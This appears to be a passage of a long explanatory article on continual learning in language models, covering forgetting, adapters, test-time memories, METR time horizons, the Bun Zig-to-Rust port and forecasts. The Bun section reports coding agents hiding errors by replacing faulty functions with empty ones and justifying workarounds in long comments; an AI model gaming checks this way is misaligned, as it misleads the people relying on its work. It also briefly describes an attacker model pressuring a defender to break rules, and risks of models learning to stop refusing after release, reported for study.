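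The database also forces an agent to explore, because the agent has to go back to the tables for each question. In the board game, an agent can play ten times with the same mediocre deck without trying another. A memory system can't preserve lessons the agent never had the chance to learn, so this part of the problem is closer to curiosity or planning than to memory, and a longer context window would do little to solve it.

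None of this explains why the board-game results changed between July and October, even though the game and the kinds of feedback stayed much the same. The models had changed, which favours the engineering view. But as Patel's view predicts, the gains from notes are largest where the agent can write down a fact or a program, and they disappear when the puzzles need a rule the agent hasn't seen before.

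His view also predicts an early plateau, but there is little evidence on this. Epoch AI tried runs of 18 playthroughs as well as 10, and dropped the longer runs in September because the extra practice consistently made little difference. That was before it reported Opus 5.5's gain, however, and most of the models it had tested until then hardly learned in 10 playthroughs either. Ten playthroughs take an experienced person 20 to 40 hours, and the average task in *EdgeBench* takes an expert about 57 hours, whereas Patel's test for a video editor lasts six months.

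## Can models learn by changing their weights after release?

Training a model's weights helped with unfamiliar puzzle rules when notes and saved programs didn't, so training can teach a model something more general than a record of past answers. A model that trained on its own work after release might improve in ways that notes don't allow. Developers rarely train their leading models this way, largely because of catastrophic forgetting.

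### How learning one task damages another

Suppose a network has two weights, w₁ and w₂. It multiplies its first input by w₁ and its second by w₂, then adds the results. Task A is to output 2 when both inputs are 1, which the network does with both weights at 1. Task B is to output 3 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. The second weight has no effect on task B, so training on B leaves it at 1 and raises w₁ from 1 to 3. The network then gets B right, but it now outputs 4 instead of 2 on A.

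The model could have learned B without forgetting A, because weights of 3 and −1 solve both tasks. Training on B alone didn't find that solution because B's examples didn't change w₂. The weights of a language model contribute to many abilities, so the same forgetting can happen on a much larger scale.

The three classic remedies are replay, regularisation and added capacity. Replay mixes old examples of A into the training on B, which here leads the network to 3 and −1. Regularisation penalises changes to weights that matter for A. If the penalty on moving w₁ is as strong as the pull of task B, w₁ stops at 2 and both answers are wrong by 1. The best-known method of this kind is DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation, from 2017, which IBM describes as slowing changes to weights the system has identified as critical. Adding capacity, here a new weight of 2 that the network uses only for B,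 leaves A intact, but something has to recognise which task the network has been given.

Replay is usually the practical choice for large models, according to *MSSR* (2026). Regularisation requires a reliable estimate of each weight's importance, across billions of weights, and adding parts to the model complicates deployment. But replay requires more computation as a model gains experience, because there is more to rehearse, as *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) notes. People outside the company that built a model also often lack its original training data. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) addresses this by having the model generate the replay examples.

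### How much do language models forget?

The damage varies widely. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists one study in which scores on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, fell by about 2 per cent, and another in which they fell by about 10 per cent and larger models forgot more. A third found that some models got much worse while others barely changed. The damage also depends on the type of ability. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning through Model Growth* (2025), training models on a series of tasks improved their knowledge of particular domains but weakened their reasoning and reading comprehension.

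Models still have some of the abilities they appear to lose after extra training. One listed study concluded that the training had mostly skewed how the model identifies the task it is given. Another traced most of the decline to a reduced ability to follow instructions.

Han, Song and Park (2026) found in *A Deafening Silence* that much of the forgetting was concentrated in the output embeddings of tokens that rarely appeared in the new training text. A token's output embedding is the set of weights a language model uses to score that token as the next one to write. A small change to the training procedure removed between 39 and 68 per cent of the forgetting in models of 160 million to 12 billion weights, without making them worse at the new material. Repairing the same embeddings after training recovered less than 5 per cent of what was lost. These results suggest that models can learn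 the same material with less forgetting, though a good part of it remained.

### Training only a few of the weights

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the model and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. The model then multiplies by W + BA instead of W, where W is a large table of numbers in the original model and B and A are two narrow tables. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16 (the width of the narrow tables), B and A together contain 131,072, or 1/128 as many. A company can train one adapter for each customer or task, and removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. Transformer reported in January 2026 that Google let business customers tune Gemini models this way.

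The adapter still affects every token the model processes, so a model can do badly at other tasks while the adapter is in use. Sparse memory finetuning tries to avoid this. Lin and colleagues replaced one layer of a model with a memory of a million slots, each holding a list of trainable numbers. For each token, the model looks up only the few slots that match it best. New training then proceeds in three steps:

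1. The software counts how often the new text uses each slot.
2. It compares those counts with 1,000 batches of ordinary training text.
3. It updates the 500 slots that are most specific to the new text and freezes everything else.

The score for slot i is

score(i) = (share of the new text's lookups that use slot i) × log((1,000 + 1) / (bᵢ + 1))

where bᵢ is the number of ordinary batches that use the slot. If all 1,000 do, the logarithm is zero and the slot stays frozen, however much the new fact depends on it. The slot may be helping with grammar, for example.

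Lin and colleagues tested this by training a model with 1.3 billion weights on paraphrases of 1,000 trivia facts, one fact after another. Its score on an unrelated set of questions fell by 89 per cent after ordinary training of all the weights, by 71 per cent with LoRA and by 11 per cent with sparse memory. Sparse memory learned the new facts at least as well as the other two methods.

The comparison depends partly on the training settings. With a different optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), LoRA's score on the unrelated questions fell by only about a third, but it also learned fewer facts. The model's score on those questions was low to begin with, apparently about 0.14 out of 1.

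Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, showed that developers can add such a memory to an existing model. They replaced three layers of a 0.5-billion-weight Qwen model with memory layers, then trained the new layers on general instructions to repair the damage from the replacement. The model later learned new facts with little forgetting. The version they compared it with, in which all weights were trainable, barely learned the new material, so it was a weak baseline.

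### Twenty invented facts

The model may already have partly known many of the thousand trivia facts. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, avoided this problem by inventing facts, such as that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10°C. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on 20 of these facts one at a time, permanently merging each new adapter into the model before training on the next fact.

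The questions tested whether a model could draw conclusions from the fact, such as whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen (it would melt). A model trained on the same statement in two fixed formats could often repeat the fact but not draw such conclusions. Training on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences, mostly fixed this.

The varied examples also reduced forgetting. After training on all 20 facts, the model trained on repeated statements answered 1 per cent of questions about the first 19 correctly, and the model trained on varied examples answered 46 per cent. Surprisingly, forgetting depended on how the later facts were taught. In a separate test with ten later facts, accuracy on the original fact was 44 to 48 per cent if the later ones were taught with varied examples and 8 to 9 per cent if they weren't. How the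 original fact had been taught made no clear difference.

Models trained on repeated statements kept some trace of a fact even when they could no longer answer any question about it. In these cases, a model typically retained 69 per cent of the increase in likelihood that training had given to the original statement.

Still, 46 per cent after only 20 facts is a poor result, since an agent would encounter that many in a morning. When O'Neill and colleagues put the relevant fact in the prompt instead, the untrained model scored 91 per cent, though the marking was more lenient. For isolated facts, a note in the prompt currently works better than changing the weights.

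### Training a cache instead of the model

*Cartridges*, a method published in 2025, changes no weights at all. It trains a short key-value cache to stand in for a long document. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. The software splits the document into chunks, and the model writes questions and answers about each one.
2. One copy of the model, the teacher, receives the relevant chunk as ordinary text.
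3. A second copy, the student, receives the trainable cache instead.
4. Training adjusts the numbers in the cache until the student's predictions match the teacher's.

The resulting cache is 10 to 100 times smaller than the ordinary one. At 50 times smaller, a 50,000-token manual would take the space of 1,000 tokens. The cache can't make the model forget anything, because it is separate from the model and the software can remove it.

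In the original experiments, *Cartridges* (2025) found that training a cache worked better than training a LoRA adapter on the same documents, on questions about the documents and on other tasks. A model could also use several separately trained caches together. The method reduces the computing resources needed to consult the same material repeatedly. But the student learns to match the predictions of a teacher that has the document in its context, so it inherits the teacher's limits. If the teacher can't learn a skill from a year of transcripts, this training won't give the student that skill either.

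### Memories that train while the model reads

Test-time training goes further and updates part of a model on the text it is processing. Google's Titans, from the end of 2024, attaches a small neural network to the main model as a long-term memory. Like attention, the memory uses keys and values, but it stores each pair by adjusting its own weights M:

M ← (1 − α)M − η∇‖M(k) − v‖²

The last term measures how far the memory's output for key k is from the value v, and the gradient ∇ gives the change in weights that would reduce this error. η sets the size of the step, and α sets how quickly old content fades. Titans also carries part of each change over to the next step. The memory's weights barely change for an expected pair but change more as pairs become more surprising, while the main model stays frozen.

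*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) extended this idea. A standard transformer has parts that adapt to every token and parts that never change after training. The paper's design, Hope, adds a chain of blocks that update at different speeds. One block might change every few hundred tokens and another every few thousand, so the slower block may still have information that the faster one has lost.

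The researchers trained several designs from scratch, with up to 1.3 billion weights and on up to 100 billion tokens. The standard transformer averaged 53.4 on common-sense tests, compared with 55.6 for an earlier test-time training design, 56.8 for Titans and 58.0 for Hope. Titans and Hope were much worse than the transformer at exact lookup. When the model had to find one entry among similar ones in 16,000 tokens, the transformer scored 61.4, Hope 14.8 and Titans 8.2. A version of Hope that kept ordinary attention scored 60.8.

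For the tests of continual learning, Behrouz and colleagues converted Llama 3 models of 3 and 8 billion weights and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. In one test, the model studied material on two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, and then had to translate both into English. Ordinary in-context learning did far worse with the two in sequence than with each one alone. With both languages in sequence, Hope with three added levels of memory did nearly as well as ordinary in-context learning did on a single language.

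Behrouz and colleagues regard forgetting as a natural consequence of compressing experience into a network of limited capacity, and they don't claim to have solved it. Bing Liu, who wrote the textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Hope probably just makes the model "forget a little bit less", and that people still have to prepare its training data. Hope's updates also take place as the model reads, so the provider would have to save each user's changed weights for the learning to last until the next session.

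### Facts and skills

Most of these experiments test whether models can learn facts or documents, which an agent can already keep in files. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and would like agents to become better programmers through experience, but leave that to future work.

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a skill. Qwen3-8B had to follow a set of complex rules while a second model tried to persuade it to break them. The attacker changed its tactics as the defender improved, so memorised replies were of limited use. The defender faced 100 scenarios in five groups of 20, while software trained an adapter in the background and loaded each new version into the running model. The software also kept recent conversations and reused them for up to 50 updates.

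The untrained model resisted 27.2 per cent of attacks. With examples from earlier scenarios in its context, it resisted 24.1 per cent, so in-context learning didn't help. After training with the best method, it resisted 75.2 per cent. It also did much better on groups of scenarios it hadn't yet seen (61.2 per cent against 28.3), and its performance on earlier ones fell by about half as much.

This is good evidence that training can succeed where examples in context fail. But a program could check every reply against the rules, which gave the model a clear reward that few workplaces could supply. Fallah and colleagues also measured forgetting only on earlier scenarios, so the model may have lost unrelated abilities such as mathematics.

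| Method | Model size (weights) | What the model learned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse memory | 1.3 billion | 1,000 trivia facts | 11% loss on unrelated questions, against 71% with LoRA |
| Adapters merged in sequence | 4 billion | 20 invented facts | 46% of questions about earlier facts correct |
| Blocks that update at different speeds | 3 and 8 billion | Translation from two languages, one after the other | Close to the ordinary result for one language |
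| Adapter trained during use | 8 billion | Following rules under attack | 75.2% of attacks resisted, up from 27.2% |

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has trained its Composer model on customers' real sessions and updated it as often as every five hours. Composer learns a skill from use this way, but all customers share the updated model, so it doesn't learn how one particular team works. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, a short essay on a personal website, calls this sort of retraining a "bandaid", arguing that it improves a model's general understanding of the world but leaves it with no record of its own situation. Saved files can supply some of that record, so the objection applies most strongly to retraining without them.

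### Few examples and no clear reward

A single user provides very little training material. Patel might correct an editor's cut once and never mention it again. Software can get more training out of this material. O'Neill and colleagues made 24 examples from one sentence, and Fallah and colleagues reused each conversation many times. With one of their training methods, however, keeping conversations for 25 updates worked best, and keeping them for 50 destabilised the model.

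Knowing what the correction means is harder. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that one reply may imply several changes that apply in different circumstances, or none that the model should keep. If a user writes "too long", the lesson might apply to this email, all emails or only emails to the boss. An agent with a written note can reconsider it in each new situation, but a model that learned the lesson through a weight update has to apply it to the right cases without that reminder.

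Another model could act as judge and provide a reward when users don't. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) lists known problems with this: language models judge with systematic biases, training too hard on a substitute for the real goal eventually worsens performance on the real goal, and repeatedly training a model on its own output can degrade it. Tests and merged changes give fairly reliable signals for coding, which may be why Cursor could begin there. A developer could also update weights only when the outcome is clear and keep everything else as notes. That would be safer but would keep much of what an editor learns out of the weights.

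### The cost of many different models

Providers keep costs down by processing many customers' requests together on the same weights. If every customer had a different model, providers would lose much of that saving. At four bits per weight, a full copy of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights takes 1.4 terabytes, so each customer's copy would fill the memory of 18 H100 chips. An adapter a thousandth of that size would take 1.4 gigabytes, and customers could still share the main model.

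Models that change their weights during use are harder to serve. Titans has to compute gradients and store extra numbers for them, and nearly all of Hope's weights can change in a session. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that companies could still find the cost worthwhile. An employer that pays a senior engineer $200,000 a year might well pay for a model that had learned the company's code and habits. *Learning through Discernment* studies small models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, that could learn on a user's own device so that private data never has to leave it.

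A newer model can use an older model's notes but not its adapter. Training a new adapter is manageable if the provider has kept the training examples.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning after release is the loss of certification, not the computing power required. A released model builds up test results, security reviews and outside approvals, all of which refer to one particular set of weights. The paper proposes a method of learning that doesn't alter the released file. But if the model behaves differently after learning, the earlier tests may no longer apply, even though the file is the same.

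The computer scientist Yejin Choi made the same point about safety tests at Davos in January 2026, according to Transformer. A model that refuses dangerous requests today might stop refusing after it learns to describe those requests differently. Users could also teach it bad behaviour on purpose. And if each customer's model learns separately, the developer has to worry about thousands of variants.

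Developers already test the new versions they release every few months. For daily updates, they could collect experience during the day, train overnight, run a fixed set of tests and return to the previous version if any score fell. Adapters make it easy to switch back. Developers could also restrict which weights may change and watch the model more closely in use. But automated tests can't replace a thorough review by people looking for new ways the model could cause harm, and nobody can repeat such a review every five hours. Frequent small updates would therefore be acceptable only if developers could show that each one changed little outside its purpose.

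### Is a breakthrough already within reach?

In AI forecasting, an overhang is a gap between what existing parts could do and what anyone has built from them, so that one advance could bring a sudden jump in capability. In early 2026, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argued that language models may have such an overhang. They lack a pathway from their context to their weights, and Titans and Hope suggest that developers can build one. If these methods work at full scale, developers could add them to models that are already very capable. According to the essay, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, has mentioned Titans as a possibility for future Gemini models.

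The weak point is the size of the models tested. The original Titans experiments used models with up to 760 million weights, and Hope was trained from scratch at 1.3 billion, while Kimi K3 has about 2,000 times as many. Many ideas that help small models don't help large ones, as MiniMax found with its first hybrid design.

A reader's reply to the essay suggests that the lack of progress is instead due to a lack of suitable training data. In its account, Titans may already be capable of crude continual learning, but nobody has trained it on the right material. Books and PDFs rarely show someone failing, getting feedback and slowly improving. A rich company could collect such data, or a model could generate it through reinforcement learning. Generating it would be expensive, because it requires long tasks with rewards that the model can't get by cheating.

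Nearly two years after Titans, no leading developer has announced a model that updates its own weights for each user. This counts somewhat against the overhang argument, since Google had good reason to try, but a method could work and still be too expensive to serve or too hard to test for safety. The evidence against the argument would be stronger if a published attempt with at least 100 billion weights found that the advantage over a frozen model with good notes disappeared. If the advantage held at that size, for skills as well as facts, the argument would be much more convincing.

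### A missing method more than a law of networks

Forgetting doesn't appear to be inevitable in neural networks. Developers routinely train one model on thousands of tasks mixed together, and it learns them all. Models forget when they learn tasks in sequence, and varied examples, sparse updates and better optimisers all reduce this forgetting. A network of fixed size must eventually discard something, as Behrouz and colleagues say. But a lack of space can't explain the failures after 20 facts in a model of 4 billion weights, because the same model had already learned far more than that in its original training.

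Deployment costs vary by customer, and many businesses can already afford adapters. Having to test a model limits how often it can change more than whether it can change at all.

Nobody has publicly demonstrated a large model that works at a job for months, decides which experiences to learn from, becomes more skilled and keeps its other abilities. Each experiment has shown part of this, usually with researchers choosing the lessons. Agents that keep notes also have trouble choosing what to keep, and some saved almost nothing useful until somebody told them what to write. A better way to protect old weights would not fix that, so choosing what to learn now looks like the larger gap. More training of the present kind could close it, or it could need a new idea.

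## What longer tasks and past forecasts show

Most experiments on notes and weight updates are small and recent. The record of how large a job agents can finish goes back further, and the first dated forecasts about continual learning are now reaching their deadlines.

### Measuring a job by how long it takes a person

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the size of a job by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the method uses more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity:

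1. METR pays experienced people to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on estimates instead.
2. The agent makes six separate attempts at each task.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs.
4. The horizon is the time at which that chance is one half.

The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

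where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. If h is 16 hours and β is 1, the agent should succeed on half of 16-hour tasks and 80 per cent of 4-hour tasks.

Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer steps, so the horizon isn't the time an agent spends working. The 50 per cent chance is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

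### Horizons have grown faster than windows

| Model | 50 per cent time horizon | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 60 minutes | 200,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 320 minutes | 200,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours | 1 million |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (evaluated March 2026) | At least 16 hours | 1 million |

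In about 13 months the horizon grew at least sixteenfold, while the window grew fivefold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 had windows of the same size, yet the horizon grew more than fivefold between them, so agents can take on much longer tasks without a larger window. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, attributes the growth mainly to models being more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

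Larger windows may still have helped. GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and a window of about 8,000 tokens. Over the three years between GPT-4 and Mythos Preview, the horizon grew at least 270-fold and the window about 120-fold. The table also doesn't show that any agent overflowed its window, since sixteen hours of a person's work could fit into a million tokens if the agent takes a direct route.

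The figures are uncertain, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its original tasks ranged from one second to 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). When an agent completes most of the longest tasks, there is little data for fitting a curve, so the value for Mythos Preview is only a lower bound.

In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. The table's first two values predate the correction. Even if it cut Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20 per cent and left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unchanged, Opus 4.5's would still be more than four times as long.

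The choice of tasks matters more. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January, GPT-5's rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. METR says the new estimates generally fall within the old margins of error, so those margins are wide.

Mythos Preview, added on 8 May, is the last entry in the tracker's log. METR lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the models without a time-horizon estimate, and says it can't measure every release.

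### Tasks for a newcomer

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained so that they are fair to both people and agents. It advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would probably be faster. A 16-hour horizon therefore means that an agent succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a capable newcomer two working days. It does not measure whether the agent would be more useful after six months.

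The horizon is therefore good evidence about only one of the two problems that people call a lack of memory, which is losing track during a task. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent that kept losing track would do badly at this, so the rising horizon suggests that agents lose track less often or recover better when they do. But every attempt starts afresh, so the test can't measure whether agents learn from one job to the next.

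METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. A program can score them, and they rarely require dealing with other people. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole rather than by automatic tests. METR found that time horizons grew similarly in other fields, but it expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

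### Half a million lines in 11 days

In May 2026, one engineer used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, a 535,496-line program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The engineer, Sumner, estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

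The job was too large for any context window. At ten tokens a line, the original code alone would fill a million-token window five times. The agents generated 690 million tokens and read 5.9 billion uncached tokens, which cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

Sumner divided the work into about 50 workflows, each a loop that gave small tasks to many copies of Claude. At the busiest times 64 copies were running, in four separate working copies of the code. The project went through these stages:

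1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the results up as a porting guide.
2. Agents examined how long the program needed each piece of data to stay in memory, which Rust requires programmers to make explicit, and recorded the answers in a shared table.
3. They translated three files as a trial, then all 1,448.
4. The new code didn't compile. The compiler listed about 16,000 errors, and a workflow divided them among the 64 copies by package and file.
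5. Agents got the basic commands working, then fixed failing tests until the full suite passed on all six supported platforms.

One agent wrote each piece of code, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, a reviewer noticed that code the compiler had accepted would free a block of memory while another component was still using it.

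The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that translating Bun to Rust took about two days and fixing the compiler errors took about 12 hours. Much of the remaining time was spent getting the program to pass its tests.

### What the engineer supplied

Sumner made the decisions that shaped the project. He had translated another program into Zig by hand when he first built Bun, and that experience persuaded him to convert everything at once and stay close to the original code. Few projects start with as complete a definition of success as his test suite, which had more than a million checks. The suite was written in a third language, TypeScript, so it worked on the new version without changes.

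He spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and changing their instructions when something went wrong. Two minutes into the full translation, agents were undoing one another's work with version-control commands, so he banned those commands. Later, some agents hid errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, and wrote long comments to justify other workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

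This is close to the method in Patel's saxophone story. It worked here because each lesson fit in a sentence and a program could check the result. But Sumner did much of the learning. He recognised the patterns in the agents' mistakes and decided what future agents needed to know, which agents with persistent memory still often do badly.

The project was also easier to divide than its size suggests. METR would count a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Most of the Bun port was like this, with files to translate and errors to fix, so it doesn't show that an agent has a horizon of three working years. Some parts were harder to separate. For example, to break up circular dependencies between packages, agents had to decide where each piece of code belonged across the whole program, write down the plan and then carry it out.

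The new version introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One was effectively a memory failure. An agent had used a temporary value for a storage limit and left a comment in the code saying that a later phase would supply the right one, but nothing required later agents to act on the comment, and none did. As a result, the limit on stored file names fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects exceeded it.

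Even so, the Rust version worked. Claude Code has used it since 17 June, and Willison (2026) found the unreleased Bun version number in his copy of Claude Code.

### How often people still step in

OpenAI's researchers give agents work closer to an ordinary job. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours.

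Those tasks are shorter than the horizons METR measured for leading models in early 2026. The two figures don't contradict each other, because nobody helps the agent in METR's tests and half of the attempts at tasks as long as the horizon fail. But they suggest that a long horizon on tidy tasks doesn't necessarily mean an agent can work alone for that long in a real laboratory.

People may have intervened because the agent lacked knowledge of the workplace, but OpenAI doesn't report their reasons. A researcher might instead have changed her mind, given vague instructions or stepped in to save time. It would help to know how often people repeated something an agent had learned in an earlier session, since better memory could have prevented those interventions. OpenAI also used an automated classifier to judge which tasks succeeded and how long a person would have needed, and it left out tasks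 with uncertain outcomes.

Other evidence in the same report favours the engineering view. OpenAI's staff say agents are excellent at troubleshooting the company's internal research systems, and one team has stopped its sessions helping researchers with experiments because attendance fell. Such troubleshooting requires knowledge specific to one workplace, and agents apparently pick up enough of it from code and documents to replace some of the help colleagues used to give. OpenAI also found that agents did very little high-level planning.

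### Forecasts that are due

On No Priors' *The 2026 AI Forecast* (2025), a podcast episode released on 19 December 2025, Sholto Douglas predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, as quoted by Transformer. He didn't define "satisfying". A reasonable test would be an agent, available to customers, that keeps improving at ordinary jobs for months, chooses for itself what to learn and doesn't lose other abilities. It could use notes or weight updates. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* sets a similar standard, in which an agent can use the failures of a task from 200 days ago to do better today.

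With the year nearly over, no public system has met that test. Pathways AI, writing after July, described continual learning as still "entirely explicit", with software inserting text files into the context. It also complained that Claude's memory often brought up irrelevant facts. In August, on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel still considered such files inadequate. Douglas was right to expect progress, since agents started to learn measurably from practice during 2026. But on the public evidence his forecast looks set to fail, although he may have seen systems inside Anthropic that outsiders haven't.

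Patel made a more modest forecast for the same year. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he wrote that laboratories would "probably release something next year which they call continual learning", and that it would be real progress but well short of human ability. Anthropic's "dreaming" reviews of an agent's notes fit his description, although Anthropic doesn't call them continual learning.

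*When Memories Get Good* predicted that note-based continual learning would become "quite useful over 2026 and 2027". The forecast period is only half over, but the savings on database questions and the recent gains at Epoch AI's board game suggest the prediction is on track. "Quite useful" is also a much lower standard than Douglas's.

Another forecast due at the end of 2026 concerns long tasks more than memory. In 2025, Douglas and his colleague Trenton Bricken told Patel to expect agents that could do someone's taxes from a single request, including finding receipts and emailing people for missing invoices. Patel gave even odds for 2028 instead. In mid-2026, he argued in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast) that agents had improved slowly at using computers partly because images fill the context quickly, but mostly because developers can't send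 a thousand copies of an agent to practise on a real shopping site. If he is right and the tax forecast fails, that would be evidence of a problem with present training methods more than with memory.

Forecasts of task length, by contrast, have tended to be too low. The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) predicted in mid-January how far the 50 per cent horizon would rise during the year, and by early March the prediction already looked too low. A month before that prediction, Patel had observed that models were becoming more impressive as fast as the optimists predicted, but "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict".

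### Forecasts that are still open

| Forecaster | What would have to happen | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, February 2026 | A single model learns on the job (a good chance) | February 2027 to February 2028 |
| Amodei, February 2026 | An AI video editor passes Patel's six-month test (about even odds) | February 2027 to February 2029 |
| An author of *AI 2027*, June 2025 | AI learns on the job as a person does (even odds) | End of 2028 |
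| Patel, June 2025 | The same, for any office job (even odds) | 2032 |
| Patel, December 2025 | Continual learning reaches human level | About 2030 to 2036 |

Patel's 2032 forecast requires AI that "learns on the job as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human" in any white-collar work, so an agent that learned only programming this way wouldn't fulfil it. He later forecast that human-level learning "may take another 5 to 10 years", but it isn't clear whether he was counting from December 2025 or from the first release he expected in 2026. A single forecast at even odds is also hard to judge, since a good forecaster should miss half of them.

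The date in the third row comes from a reply to Patel's essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) site. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, describes developers retraining their models every week and then every day, partly on data from real jobs, before finding a more elegant method later in 2027. Cursor's updates every few hours already resemble the first stage, though only for one coding product. In a reply to Patel's December essay, an advocate of the scenario still expected this sequence but thought it would take longer.

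The author disagrees with Patel mainly about the speed of research. He expects AI to become better than people at programming first, and then to help researchers find, within months, a method of continual learning that might otherwise have taken until 2032. Finding one that early would not show that the problem was easy or that known methods were enough to solve it.
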